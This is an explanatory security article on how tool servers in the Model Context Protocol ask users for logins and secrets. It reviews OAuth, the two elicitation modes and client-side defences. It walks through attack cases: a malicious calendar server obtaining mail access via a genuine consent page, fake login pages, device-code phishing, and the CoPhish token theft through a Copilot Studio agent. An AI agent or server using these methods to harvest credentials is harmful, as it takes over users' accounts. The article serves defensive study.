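# Requests for credentials in tool-using AI agents: security risks and client-side defences

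## How can a tool server ask a user to log in or supply a secret?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as writing text. To do anything outside the conversation, such as reading a calendar or changing a file in a code repository, the agent needs a connection to the relevant software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections. It defines the messages that pass between a client (the AI application the user runs) and a tool server (a program that offers the client tools such as "search issues" or "send mail"). Some tool servers run on the user's computer and others on a company's machines. In July 2026 the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some of those downloads come from automated builds, so the figure is not a count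 of users, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

Many tools are of little use without access to an account. A tool server that reads private code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, must present a credential that GitHub accepts. This can be a password, an API key (a long secret string that identifies a program or its user) or a token that GitHub issues after a login. If the server has no credential, it can send the user a request through the client to log in or supply a secret. A malicious server can send the same kind of request. What it can gain depends mainly on who receives the token in the normal procedure and what the user agrees to by clicking.

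### A tool call that stops halfway

Suppose a user asks an assistant to list the open issues in a private GitHub repository. The model writes a tool name and arguments, which the client sends to the tool server in a `tools/call` message. The server looks for a stored permission to use this person's GitHub account and finds none.

Under the current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, the server then ends the call early, following the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). Instead of the list of issues, it returns an `input_required` result. The `inputRequests` field contains the server's requests to the user, and the `requestState` field can hold the server's own record of the interrupted job. The client presents the requests to the user, then resends the original tool call under a new message number. It puts the user's answers in `inputResponses` and copies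 back any `requestState` without reading it. The server then either finishes the job or requests input again.

The retry carries everything the server needs, so the server does not have to remember the interrupted call, and any machine belonging to the same operator can handle the retry. However, the note travels through the client, which could alter it. Servers must therefore treat a returned note as possibly forged. They must also protect it with a cryptographic check unless tampering could at worst make the request fail.

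MCP calls this way of putting a question to the user elicitation, and the message is `elicitation/create`. A server may send one only in reply to a client that has called a tool, read a resource (a file or other data the server offers) or fetched a prompt template. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) concludes that a user "is never prompted out of nowhere", since every request goes back to something the user or the user's agent started. This is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because an agent may make dozens of tool calls to carry out one instruction, and the prompt can belong to a call the user never knew about. Even after the user refuses, a server may return the same request on each retry until it has what it needs.

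With each message, the client declares which modes of elicitation it supports, and servers must not use any others.

### How OAuth gives access without a password

GitHub uses OAuth for the login itself. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account with another service. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the practice it replaced, in which users gave the program their password. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could do far more with the account than its task required. To shut out one program, a user had to change the password, which shut out all the others too. With OAuth, the user logs in only at the service's own authorization server, and the program receives a token with limited permissions.

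Hardt and colleagues call the program that wants access the "client". The word is a trap here, because in the GitHub example that program is the tool server, and the AI application plays no part in the exchange beyond opening the browser. Following the parameters in GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, the procedure runs like this:

1. The tool server's operator registers it with GitHub in advance. GitHub issues a public client ID and a client secret, and the operator files a redirect URI, the address to which GitHub should send users back.
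2. The user's browser opens GitHub's authorization page. The link carries the client ID, the redirect URI, the scope (the list of permissions the server wants), a random value called `state`, and a value called `code_challenge`.
3. The user logs in at GitHub and approves the request on a consent page that lists the permissions. The tool server sees neither the password nor any second factor.
4. GitHub sends the browser to the redirect URI with an authorization code, which expires after ten minutes, and with the same `state` value.
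5. The tool server sends the code straight to GitHub, together with its client ID, its client secret and a value called `code_verifier`. GitHub replies with an access token.
6. The tool server attaches the access token to each request it makes to GitHub on the user's behalf.

Using an intermediate code keeps the token out of the browser, where values in a web address can leak to other parties. A stolen code is harder to use than a stolen token because of the other values in the list.

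The redirect URI determines where the code goes. If GitHub sends codes only to an address that the operator registered, an outsider cannot redirect them by editing the link. The `state` value lets the tool server check that the login being completed is the one it started. The server generates an unguessable string at the start and checks that the browser returns with the same one. A mismatch means that a third party created the request, and GitHub tells developers to abort.

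The challenge and the verifier belong to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a one-time proof that the program redeeming the code is the one that began the login. The program generates a random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret. It puts only a hash of that string in the link:

`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))`

When the program redeems the code, it sends the verifier to GitHub, which hashes it with SHA-256 and compares the result with the challenge it received at the start. Someone who has seen the link and intercepted the code knows the challenge, but they cannot redeem the code because it is infeasible to reverse SHA-256 and recover the verifier. GitHub "strongly" recommends PKCE to developers but does not require it.

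A token's scope determines what it can do, and the service defines the available permissions. A user would notice an excessive request on the consent page, but GitHub does not always show that page. If a link specifies no scope and the user has already approved permissions for the app, GitHub skips the page and issues a token with those permissions.

Token lifetimes also vary. Hardt and colleagues describe access tokens as short-lived, to limit the harm from a leak, and pair them with refresh tokens, which a program sends only to the authorization server in exchange for new access tokens. GitHub's OAuth apps use this scheme only if the developer opts in. The access token then expires after eight hours and the refresh token after six months without use, and each refresh produces a new pair and disables the old one. Otherwise the access token has no fixed expiry, so a user who approves a tool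 server once may give it access that lasts until somebody revokes it.

All of these checks protect the exchange between the user, GitHub and the program that started the login, but none of them tests whether that program should be given access.

### Two authorizations that look alike

An MCP user may go through this procedure twice in a few minutes, each time seeing a browser window, a login page and an "approve" button. The two logins serve different purposes and produce different tokens.

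One kind of login gives the client access to the tool server, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes it in detail. The client sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it with an HTTP 401 error and a pointer to a document that names its authorization server. The client opens that server's login page in a browser, the user approves access, and the authorization server returns a code that the client exchanges for a token. Throughout this process, the client must state in a `resource` parameter which tool server the token is for, and the tool server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The client must also use PKCE. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE.

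Authorization is optional in MCP, so not every tool server needs this login. A server that the client starts on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from its environment (settings supplied at start-up), which involves no request during the conversation.

The other login gives the tool server access to a third-party service, GitHub in the example. The tool server checks the tokens it receives from the AI application, but in this login it requests a token from GitHub. The user authorises the tool server directly, and GitHub sends its tokens to the server, which stores them under the user's identity and must never pass them to the client. The client's own token does not change. Elicitation is only for this login, and a server must not use it to decide who may use the server itself.

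Developers have an obvious temptation to merge the two. The client already sends the tool server a token with every request, so the server could forward that token to GitHub and spare the user a second login. Or the client could log in to GitHub itself and hand the resulting token to the server. Both are forms of token passthrough, which Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes as accepting tokens that were not properly issued to the server and passing them on to another service. MCP prohibits it outright, for several reasons:

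- A service may apply rate limits or monitoring according to whom a token was issued to. A token that works everywhere lets its holder go around those controls.
- The tool server cannot tell its clients apart if they all arrive with tokens it cannot read, and GitHub's logs may attribute the server's actions to somebody else. After an incident, nobody can easily reconstruct who did what.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

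Separate tokens also make it easier for a server that begins as a plain relay to add its own security controls later, if it needs them. Barbettini, one of the engineers who designed the link-based requests described below, reduces the matter to two trust boundaries in the slides *URL Elicitation deep dive*. One is between the client and the tool server, and the other is between the tool server and the outside service.

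The case against passthrough is strong, but its defenders mention only briefly that the alternative requires each tool server to store its users' third-party tokens, such as those for GitHub. A user who connects accounts through five servers creates five new places from which tokens can leak. The July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless, so servers need not remember anything between messages, but they still have to store these tokens. Prohibiting passthrough also doesn't protect against a server that is malicious from the start, because the approved procedure will issue that server a token of its own.

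### The request and the three answers

An elicitation comes in one of two modes. Each request contains a `message`, a text written by the server that explains to the user why it is asking. In form mode, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* defines along with its counterpart, the server adds a description of the fields to fill in:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
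    "message": "Which repository should the search cover?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "repository": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["repository"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client draws a form from `requestedSchema` and returns the user's answers. To keep forms simple, fields can hold only text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. Servers must not use a form to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, because the answers pass through the client and may reach its logs or the model. The format does not enforce this rule, so a text field labelled "GitHub password" is still valid.

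For secrets and logins the server must use URL mode, in which the client opens a web address and the user deals with the site there:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
    "url": "<address of the tool server's connect page>",
    "message": "Connect your GitHub account to list its issues."
  }
}
```

Among other precautions, the client must show the user the full address and get their consent before opening it. It must also open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read it or see what the user types. The page may be a form for an API key, a payment page or the start of an OAuth login. These requests differ only in their address and message, so a client cannot tell from a request's structure which kind of page the user will see.

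*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025), the original proposal for URL mode, gave an example in which the link led directly to GitHub's authorization page. The current specification recommends that the link lead first to a page on the tool server's own site, where the server checks that the person in the browser is the same person who is using the client before sending the browser on to GitHub. Without this check, one user could pass the link to another and collect the other's tokens. But the extra page also means that the client's consent prompt shows the tool server's address instead of GitHub's, and the only mention of GitHub at that point may be in the message, which the server wrote.

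The client sends back one of three answers, the same three in both modes:

| Answer | What the user did | What the client returns |
|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Submitted the form, or agreed to open the link | The form's contents in form mode; nothing further in URL mode |
| `decline` | Refused explicitly, for example by clicking "No" | Normally nothing further |
| `cancel` | Closed the dialog without choosing, or the browser failed to load | Normally nothing further |

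The server might offer an alternative if the user refuses the request (`decline`), or ask again later if the user dismisses it (`cancel`).

In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the link. The user may then close GitHub's consent page without granting anything, or may grant access to every private repository they own, and the client isn't told directly which happened. The client sends the tool call again, possibly as soon as the browser opens. The server may hold that call until the login is complete, return the final result, or reply with another `input_required`. Clients should give the user a button to retry or cancel, since many logins never finish. Someone investigating an incident later can use the client's records to find which links the user agreed to open, but needs records from the third-party service and the tool server to find which permissions the user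 granted.

### How MCP arrived at two modes

The 18 June 2025 revision of MCP added elicitation, a way for servers to request additional information from users (Model Context Protocol, 2025). At first, servers could do this only through forms. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) barred servers from using these forms to request "sensitive information" but did not define the term. The requirements for clients were also weaker than they are now. A client "should" make clear which server was requesting information, whereas today it must.

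The ban was sensible, but it left servers that needed a GitHub login or an API key with no approved way to ask. On 22 July 2025, five weeks after the revision, Nate Barbettini and Wils Dawson submitted the proposal that became SEP-1036, one of MCP's numbered change proposals. They warned that without a standard method, servers would improvise workarounds or ask for API keys in forms. They intended it for collecting secrets such as passwords and keys, gaining access to third-party services, and taking payments, which must meet the card industry's security rules.

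Much of the proposal explains why other designs would not work. Having the client log in to GitHub and pass the token along was ruled out as token passthrough, and for payments it would have required every AI application to meet the card industry's rules. A feature for OAuth alone would have worked for GitHub but not for API keys or payments. Barbettini and Dawson first considered a mechanism separate from elicitation but dropped it after talks with the maintainers, reasoning that two similar ways of asking users for information would confuse developers and lead to mistakes. They also wanted links confined to the `url` field of a URL-mode request, so that a client could refuse to make any link in a form clickable and a malicious server would have one fewer place to hide a link.

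The maintainers adopted URL mode in the revision of 25 November 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2025) lists it among the major changes. The revision also narrowed and clarified the general ban on requesting sensitive information, which now covered secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions. A server could still use a form to ask for a name or an email address if the user was free to decline. Each link request now had an identifier, `elicitationId`, and the server could send a completion notice when the user had finished in the browser. A server could also reject a tool call with error -32042, which listed the links the user had to visit first.

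In July 2026 the protocol dropped the completion notice and the identifier. Until then, a server could send the client its own requests over an open connection, and earlier versions recommended, but did not require, that it do so only during a client's call. The new pattern, in which the server returns an early result and the client retries, eliminated server-initiated requests. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a completion signal no longer fitted because the client learns the outcome when it retries. The removal has little effect on security, because the notice came from the tool server and gave the client only the server's claim that a login had taken place.

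The change may well make such requests more common. In the July announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, explained that its tool server keeps no state between messages and so could not easily use elicitation before. Supabase planned to use it for confirmations, for instance before a query that deletes data, rather than for credentials. But the change also removes the same obstacle to sending login links from any stateless server.

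Other standards are following the same design. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects coding agents to the editors that display them, has adopted both modes and the three answers. As in MCP, `accept` means only consent to open the link. ACP's proposal for the feature cites SEP-1036 as a source. Because ACP agents send requests directly over an open connection, ACP keeps the identifier and completion notice that MCP dropped. It also makes explicit a rule that MCP leaves to inference. If the user's application supports forms but cannot open links, an agent that needs a password or key must not use a form instead. It must find another safe method or let the operation fail.

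## Why are requests for secrets more dangerous than other requests?

Model Context Protocol illustrates form mode with a request for a GitHub username and URL mode with a request for an API key. The user can answer either in a few seconds. A malicious server that gets the username can look up the person's public profile and perhaps write them a more convincing phishing message, but it cannot log in. If it gets the key, it can do anything the key permits, from any computer, even when the user is offline. Depending on the service, that might mean reading private files, deleting them or running up charges.

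A stolen key works until it expires or somebody revokes it, and many API keys have no expiry date. Often nothing alerts the owner in the meantime, because the service receives a valid credential and treats the request as normal. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of how MCP servers check who is calling them, found this problem in servers that log in once to Slack or Amazon Web Services (AWS) and then use the same powerful credentials for every caller, so the outside service cannot distinguish misuse from the agent's intended work. Sometimes the owner first learns of the misuse from a bill. Okta, which sells login software, cites losses of nearly $1 million at one organisation and $600,000 in AI credits at another in *Signing in without actually signing in*, its 2026 study of stolen logins for AI services.

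Revoking a stolen key ends the thief's access, but it doesn't retrieve copied files or undo what the thief did. A username is nearly harmless by comparison, though personal data can't be revoked. Okta examined 44,791 stolen JSON web tokens (signed tokens that can carry readable data about the user) and found personal details such as a name, phone number or email address in 17.7% of them. Those details remain useful to a phisher long after the tokens expire.

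### A token works for anyone who holds it

OAuth access tokens are usually bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using them, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A program adds a line to its web request containing the word `Bearer` and the token. If the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action, the service carries out the request, whoever sent it. PKCE does not help at this stage, because it protects only the authorization code.

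Multi-factor login doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token. The user provides the second factor, such as a code from their phone, while logging in, before the authorization server issues the token. After that, the token serves as proof of the completed login, so anyone with a working token doesn't have to log in. This is deliberate, because an agent could do little on its own if GitHub required a phone code for every request.

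Okta's study gives an idea of how many such tokens are in circulation. Criminals use malware called infostealers to copy saved logins from infected computers, and they release some free to attract buyers. Okta analysed one free batch, posted on 2 August 2026, which came from 5,871 machines. It contained 9,829 Google login tokens, 9,213 of them unexpired, and 561 Anthropic login tokens, 164 of them unexpired. A scan also found 24 still-valid API keys for AI services. Okta judged the login tokens by their expiry dates, so the providers may already have cancelled some of the unexpired ones. Most were browser session tokens, not tokens that a user had granted to a connected application, but a thief can replay either kind.

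Short token lifetimes only partly limit the damage. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the access token lasts one hour but comes with a refresh token. A malicious tool server that completes a login may therefore be able to renew its access when the first token expires.

Some services check more than the token. An organisation can accept requests only from approved network addresses, and newer schemes tie a token to a key on one device or in one program. These measures can stop someone from using a token copied from its rightful holder. Tying the token to a key would not stop a malicious tool server that itself asked for the token, because the server would hold the key too.

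### Two thefts from connected applications

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

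Google's investigation found that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from corporate Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They then searched the data for more secrets, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

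Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, runs internet infrastructure for other companies and published a day-by-day reconstruction. It found that the intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and returned over several days to count records and learn the system's limits. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had revoked the tokens on 20 August and told customers to reconnect, but Krebs on Security (2025) noted that Salesloft did not say in its alert that anyone had stolen them.

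Some customers had pasted secrets into support cases, although Cloudflare did not ask for them. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

The second theft began at Context AI, a company that offered consumers AI agents that could act in their other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of the web-hosting company Vercel signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context AI discovered an intruder in its cloud systems, hired a forensic firm and informed one customer. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too.

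According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep API keys. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a few more. It also warned that the breach at Context AI might affect that tool's hundreds of users across many organisations.

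Both thefts show how useful a single token can be to an attacker. In each case the attacker used one credential to look for others, and the companies whose data was at stake learned of the theft late. Neither theft involved a deceptive request. The users had granted access to genuine companies, which then lost the tokens, so these cases don't show how often a malicious server would succeed.

### Where a typed secret remains

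The 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases were there because people had typed secrets into an ordinary text box. A form in an AI application can leave copies in more places than that. Suppose a tool server breaks the rules and asks for a GitHub API key in form mode. Once the client has resent the tool call with the user's answer, the key may remain in any of these places:

| Place | How the key gets there | Does URL mode keep it out? |
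|---|---|---|
| Client memory | The client holds the form's contents in order to send them | Yes |
| Client logs | The client or a debugging tool records the resent call | Yes |
| Conversation history | The client saves the answer along with the chat | Yes |
| Model context | The client shows the answer to the model, or the server repeats it in a tool result | Only if the server never repeats it |
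| Intermediate servers | A gateway relays messages between the client and the tool server | Yes |
| Requesting server | The server receives the key and stores it for later calls | No |

Not every client makes all these copies, because MCP leaves the design of the prompt to the client. An application that shows the form in a separate window can send the answer to the server without passing it to the model. If the application collects the answer in the chat, the answer is likely to become part of the conversation, which the model processes again at each turn.

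A secret is particularly hard to contain once it is in the model's context. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an analysis of how agents handle credentials, a copy may end up in the saved conversation, records of the agent's actions, messages to other agents or the text shown to users. The model could also include the secret in a call to a different tool server.

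Leaks of this kind happen in practice, mostly through carelessness. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. A developer prints a value to check that the program works, and the agent framework feeds the printed output to the model. Skills are not tool servers, so the percentage does not apply to MCP, but a tool server that repeats a key in an error message would also expose it to the model.

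URL mode still leaves the address exposed because it passes through the client, so MCP prohibits servers from putting credentials in the address. In 2012, Jones and Hardt similarly advised against sending tokens in web addresses because someone was very likely to log them.

The requesting server receives the API key or OAuth token in every version of the procedure. Even an honest server can leak the credentials it stores. In October 2026, the AI coding tool OpenCode reported a breach that may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). URL mode is a clear improvement when the server is honest and the danger is stray copies of the credential, but it protects much less against a malicious server.

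### A ban that only honest servers obey

MCP bans using forms to ask for "secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions", so the ban depends on what the information can do. The Agent Client Protocol uses the same definition and lists refresh tokens, private keys and recovery codes among its examples. A one-time login code would also fall under this definition, although neither protocol names it.

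A date of birth is a less clear case because it only describes a person, but a bank's telephone line might accept it as part of a proof of identity. MCP lets servers decide whether to request ordinary profile information, and one of its sample forms asks for a full name, an email address and an age. That might be reasonable for a travel booking. The same form would be suspicious if it came from a server that converts file formats, but the ban would not cover it.

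The larger weakness is that the ban applies to servers, and a thief who runs one will ignore it. The rule still has some value against thieves, because a client that recognises a form asking for a password can block it without breaking any tool that follows the standard. But MCP does not require clients to look for such requests, so the user is left to spot them.

The maintainers ran into enforcement problems with a neighbouring rule that confined web addresses to the `url` field. In the discussion of Barbettini's 2025 pull request for URL mode, a reviewer objected that clients enforcing the rule strictly would reject legitimate requests, such as a form containing a draft email with links in it. The current rule is only that clients should not make such links clickable. A request for a secret is much harder to define than a web address, which a program can recognise quite reliably.

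### Could a client recognise a disguised request?

A client can check the form before the user sees it. The obvious method is to search the field names and the message for words such as "password" or "API key", which would catch careless developers and crude attacks. Field names alone reveal little. In MCP's own example of a username request, the field is called `name` and GitHub appears only in the message. A server could keep the same field and change the message to ask for a key.

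In the form's technical description, a text field can be given one of four formats (an email address, a web address, a date, or a date with a time), none of which marks the contents as secret. A client therefore can't rely on the description even to detect when to hide what the user types.

An attacker can get around a list of forbidden words in many ways. They can tell the user where to find a value without naming it, write in a language the list does not cover, or present a login code as an ordinary number. A longer list catches more of these requests but also blocks more honest ones. For instance, "token" is also the unit in which AI services measure text, so a server may have good reason to request a maximum number of tokens. A language model that judges the request as a whole would probably do better than a list, but the attacker can write the message to mislead the model as well as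 the user.

The client can also check the user's answer before sending it. Many keys have a recognisable format. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to search their data for `AKIA`, which marks long-term AWS access keys. Cloudflare found its 104 tokens by searching for known patterns and for strings random enough to be keys. A client could run a similar scan on the user's own computer and prevent the loss.

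Cloudflare's task was easier than a client's would be, though, because it was looking for its own tokens, whose format it knew, and its staff could check the results. A client would have to recognise keys from thousands of services in an instant. The figure of 104 also excludes any tokens the search missed. Scanning answers looks promising for API keys in well-known formats, but it would do little to protect passwords that people make up themselves, and almost nothing to protect a six-digit code.

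### A stranger's question in a familiar window

The user has to catch whatever these checks miss, and the setting makes that difficult. In form mode, the client draws the window and buttons, while the server supplies the text. Someone who would ignore a stranger's email has already decided to trust this application. The prompt also appears in the middle of a task the user asked for, with a reason that fits the task. An email shows a sender's address and a browser shows a login page's address, but a form inside the application doesn't show where the request came from unless the client adds that information.

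This is why clients must show which server sent the request. But the label is only as reliable as the client's information about the server. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so trust depends on the server's web address or its location on the user's computer. A user who installed a server called "GitHub tools" would find it natural for that server to request a GitHub key.

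Shen and colleagues list consent prompts and approval dialogs among the places an attacker can exploit, and *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) also describes attacks aimed at the user instead of the model. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes pasting keys straight into a chat as common behaviour, and people who do this unprompted are unlikely to object to entering them in a form. URL mode gives the user an address to inspect, but the trusted application still introduces the link, so the user may already believe the page is safe.

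## How does a malicious server obtain a token from a user who authorises it?

A malicious tool server can get into a user's account without breaking any rule of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP's URL mode, the tool server stores the third-party tokens, so once the user approves, a malicious server holds the same tokens an honest one would. *When MCP Servers Attack* assumes such an attacker, who follows the protocol and may build the server with the official developer kit.

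A malicious server can use consent phishing, a trick older than AI agents in which an attacker gets a user to grant access to the attacker's application on a genuine consent page. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) reports that attackers have used it since late 2025 against prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers posed as officials, journalists or event planners and sent links that seemed to lead to a shared file or an invitation. They had to get a stranger's attention first, whereas a tool server is already helping the user with a task.

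### A calendar tool that also asks for mail

Suppose an attacker publishes a free tool that finds gaps in people's calendars, and suppose it works well. The attacker has registered an application with Google under the tool's name, with a redirect URI on the tool's own site. The application requests permission to read the user's calendar, and also to read and send their mail. A user connects the tool and asks their assistant to find an hour for a meeting with a colleague. From there, everything happens as it would with an honest server:

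| Step | What the user sees | What the attacker's server receives |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks whether to open a link | The tool's name, its web address and the message "Connect Google Calendar to find free times" | Nothing yet |
| The tool's page sends the browser on to Google | Google's own login page, at Google's address | Nothing; the password goes to Google |
| Google asks for consent | The application's name and a list of permissions that includes mail | Nothing yet |
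| The user approves, and Google sends the browser back | A page on the tool's site confirming the connection | The authorization code, which the server exchanges for an access token and possibly a refresh token |
| The client resends the tool call | A list of free times | Continuing access to the calendar and the mail |

The client never holds the code or the tokens, so it cannot tell that a calendar tool now has access to the user's mail.

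The usual checks all pass:

- The login page is at Google's real address, so a user who inspects the address finds nothing wrong.
- The user's passkey or second factor works normally, because the user really is logging in to Google.
- The redirect URI matches the one on file, which the attacker registered.
- The `state` value comes back unchanged to the server that created it.
- PKCE succeeds because the same server generated both the verifier and the challenge.
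- The person in the browser is the person using the client, as MCP requires.

In *Weaponize the MCP*, the blogger hi120ki makes the same point about domain checks, passkeys and PKCE, and concludes that neither the user nor the authorization server can fully block the attack.

The only visible sign of the attack is the line about mail on the consent page. The line is accurate, and a user who reads it may well refuse consent. But a calendar tool could have a good reason to read mail, such as finding meeting details, or to send it, such as inviting a colleague. Many consent pages only let the user accept or refuse the whole list of permissions, so a user who wants to grant calendar access must also grant the mail access they would otherwise refuse.

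A client could sometimes spot an excessive request before opening the link. The sample link in Barbettini and Dawson's proposal goes straight to GitHub and contains `scope=repo`, which a client could read and explain to the user. If the link goes first to the tool server's own page, as the specification now recommends, the client may not be able to tell from the address which permissions the server will request.

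Registering the application is probably the attacker's main obstacle. According to hi120ki, Google asks for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to a privacy policy and terms of service. Other services have made registration much easier for MCP by supporting unauthenticated dynamic client registration, in which a program sends its name and redirect URIs to the authorization server and immediately gets a client ID. This spares users tedious set-up when connecting an AI application to a tool server. It also lets an attacker register an application without giving a company name or contact details, and register another as soon as the service disables the first. hi120ki names Atlassian and Notion among the services that offered this kind of registration.

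MCP has been moving towards a different method, in which a program publishes its details at a web address its operator controls. The service can then block a malicious operator's domain. hi120ki considers this an improvement but not a complete defence, since an attacker can own a domain too.

### False login pages and pasted keys

A malicious server can also imitate the login page instead of using the genuine consent page. The client's consent prompt would still show the tool server's address, as the user would expect in an honest login. The server's page could then send the browser to a copy of Google's login page at another address. The rule that stops the client from reading the page protects passwords on honest sites, but it also prevents the client from recognising a fake login page.

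If the user types a password into the copied login page, the attacker gets it. One-time codes do not reliably stop the attack, because some phishing pages relay each entry to the real site as the victim logs in. The attacker can then keep the resulting session. Passkeys help because a browser will not use a passkey created for Google's domain on a different one. A user with a passkey is therefore better protected against a fake login page than against a genuine consent page for a malicious application.

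In the simplest variant, the server asks the user for an API key. Model Context Protocol's sample request for one leads to a page called `set_api_key` on the tool server's own site. A malicious server can show the same page as an honest one and, like the honest one, store the key and use it for later calls. The attacker doesn't need to register an application with the service, and the user sees no consent page listing the permissions. The key carries whatever permissions the user gave it when creating it, and the server's page may include instructions for creating it.

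| | Genuine consent page | False login page | API key page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address the user sees when giving access | The service's own | The attacker's | The tool server's own |
| What the attacker gains | A token with the listed permissions | A password, a logged-in session or both | A key with its existing permissions |
| Does a passkey prevent it? | No | Usually | No |
| How the user ends the access | Remove the application in the account's security settings | Change the password and end all sessions | Revoke the key |

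The FBI warns that victims of consent phishing may change their password and assume the problem is over, even though the malicious application still has access.

Device-code phishing also misuses a genuine page. Programs on devices where typing is awkward sometimes display a short code, which the user enters on a login page elsewhere. The program that requested the code then receives the tokens. Push Security notes that people now use such codes mainly to log in to command-line tools, and that many see them daily. In February 2026, a criminal service called EvilTokens began sending people codes to enter on Microsoft's real login page. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the service had compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks. The victims passed their normal multi-factor check, and the attackers received refresh tokens for the victims' mail, files, calendars and contacts.

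A malicious tool server could use the same method, although these attacks did not involve tool servers. It could put a code in its message and link to Microsoft's real page, so even the address in the client's consent prompt would be genuine.

### CoPhish: a login button that forwards the token

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents, and publish them at a Microsoft web address. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed that someone who builds such an agent can use its "Login" button to steal tokens. The attack doesn't involve an MCP server, but the attacker is in much the same position as the operator of a malicious one, because they control a login request inside an AI product that the user trusts.

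The user receives a link to `copilotstudio.microsoft.com`. The page has a "Login" button and a greeting similar to that of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's own assistant. The button leads to Microsoft's consent page for an application that the attacker registered. After the user clicks "Accept", another Microsoft site shows a numeric code, which the user types into the chat. This step looks odd but is standard in Copilot Studio logins. The agent then receives the token, and the user can chat with it as normal.

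Builders can edit an agent's sign-in routine, so the researchers stole the token by adding one instruction, a web request that sent it to an outside address as soon as the login was complete. Microsoft's machines sent that request, so the user's network traffic showed no connection to the attacker. The builder could also make the agent use the token, for instance to read mail and pass on the contents, or could point the "Login" button at any other web address.

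Datadog Security Labs described two kinds of target. The first is an ordinary employee of an organisation in which the attacker already controls an account. By default, any member could register an application there, and employees could approve many of the permissions it requested. In the demonstration, the stolen token let the researchers read, change and send the user's mail and edit their OneNote notes. The second is an administrator who can approve applications. An attacker outside the organisation can target this person and request any permission that lets an application act on a user's behalf, because Microsoft's limits on user consent do not apply to such administrators.

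The decoded token in the write-up belongs to a "Test User", and the researchers reported no victims. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* therefore overstated the findings. CoPhish is good evidence that the method works technically, but not that criminals have used it or that many people would fall for it.

Microsoft called the technique social engineering and said it would work to address it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. It was already tightening its default consent rules, and in July 2025 it stopped ordinary users from approving broad access to SharePoint and OneDrive files without an administrator. A change planned for late October would also cover the mail, chat and calendar permissions that Datadog had listed, but not OneNote. This would greatly reduce what an attacker could take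 from an ordinary employee, but administrators would remain exposed. Both changes only limit what users may approve, so neither prevents a builder from editing the sign-in routine.

AWS and Google had responded similarly earlier in 2025 to *Phishing Cloud Credentials (AccessKeys) via MCP*, which showed a malicious MCP server using falsified login metadata to obtain cloud credentials. Both told the author that this was not a technical vulnerability. Their position is defensible because the login systems worked as designed, but it leaves users to deal with the problem.

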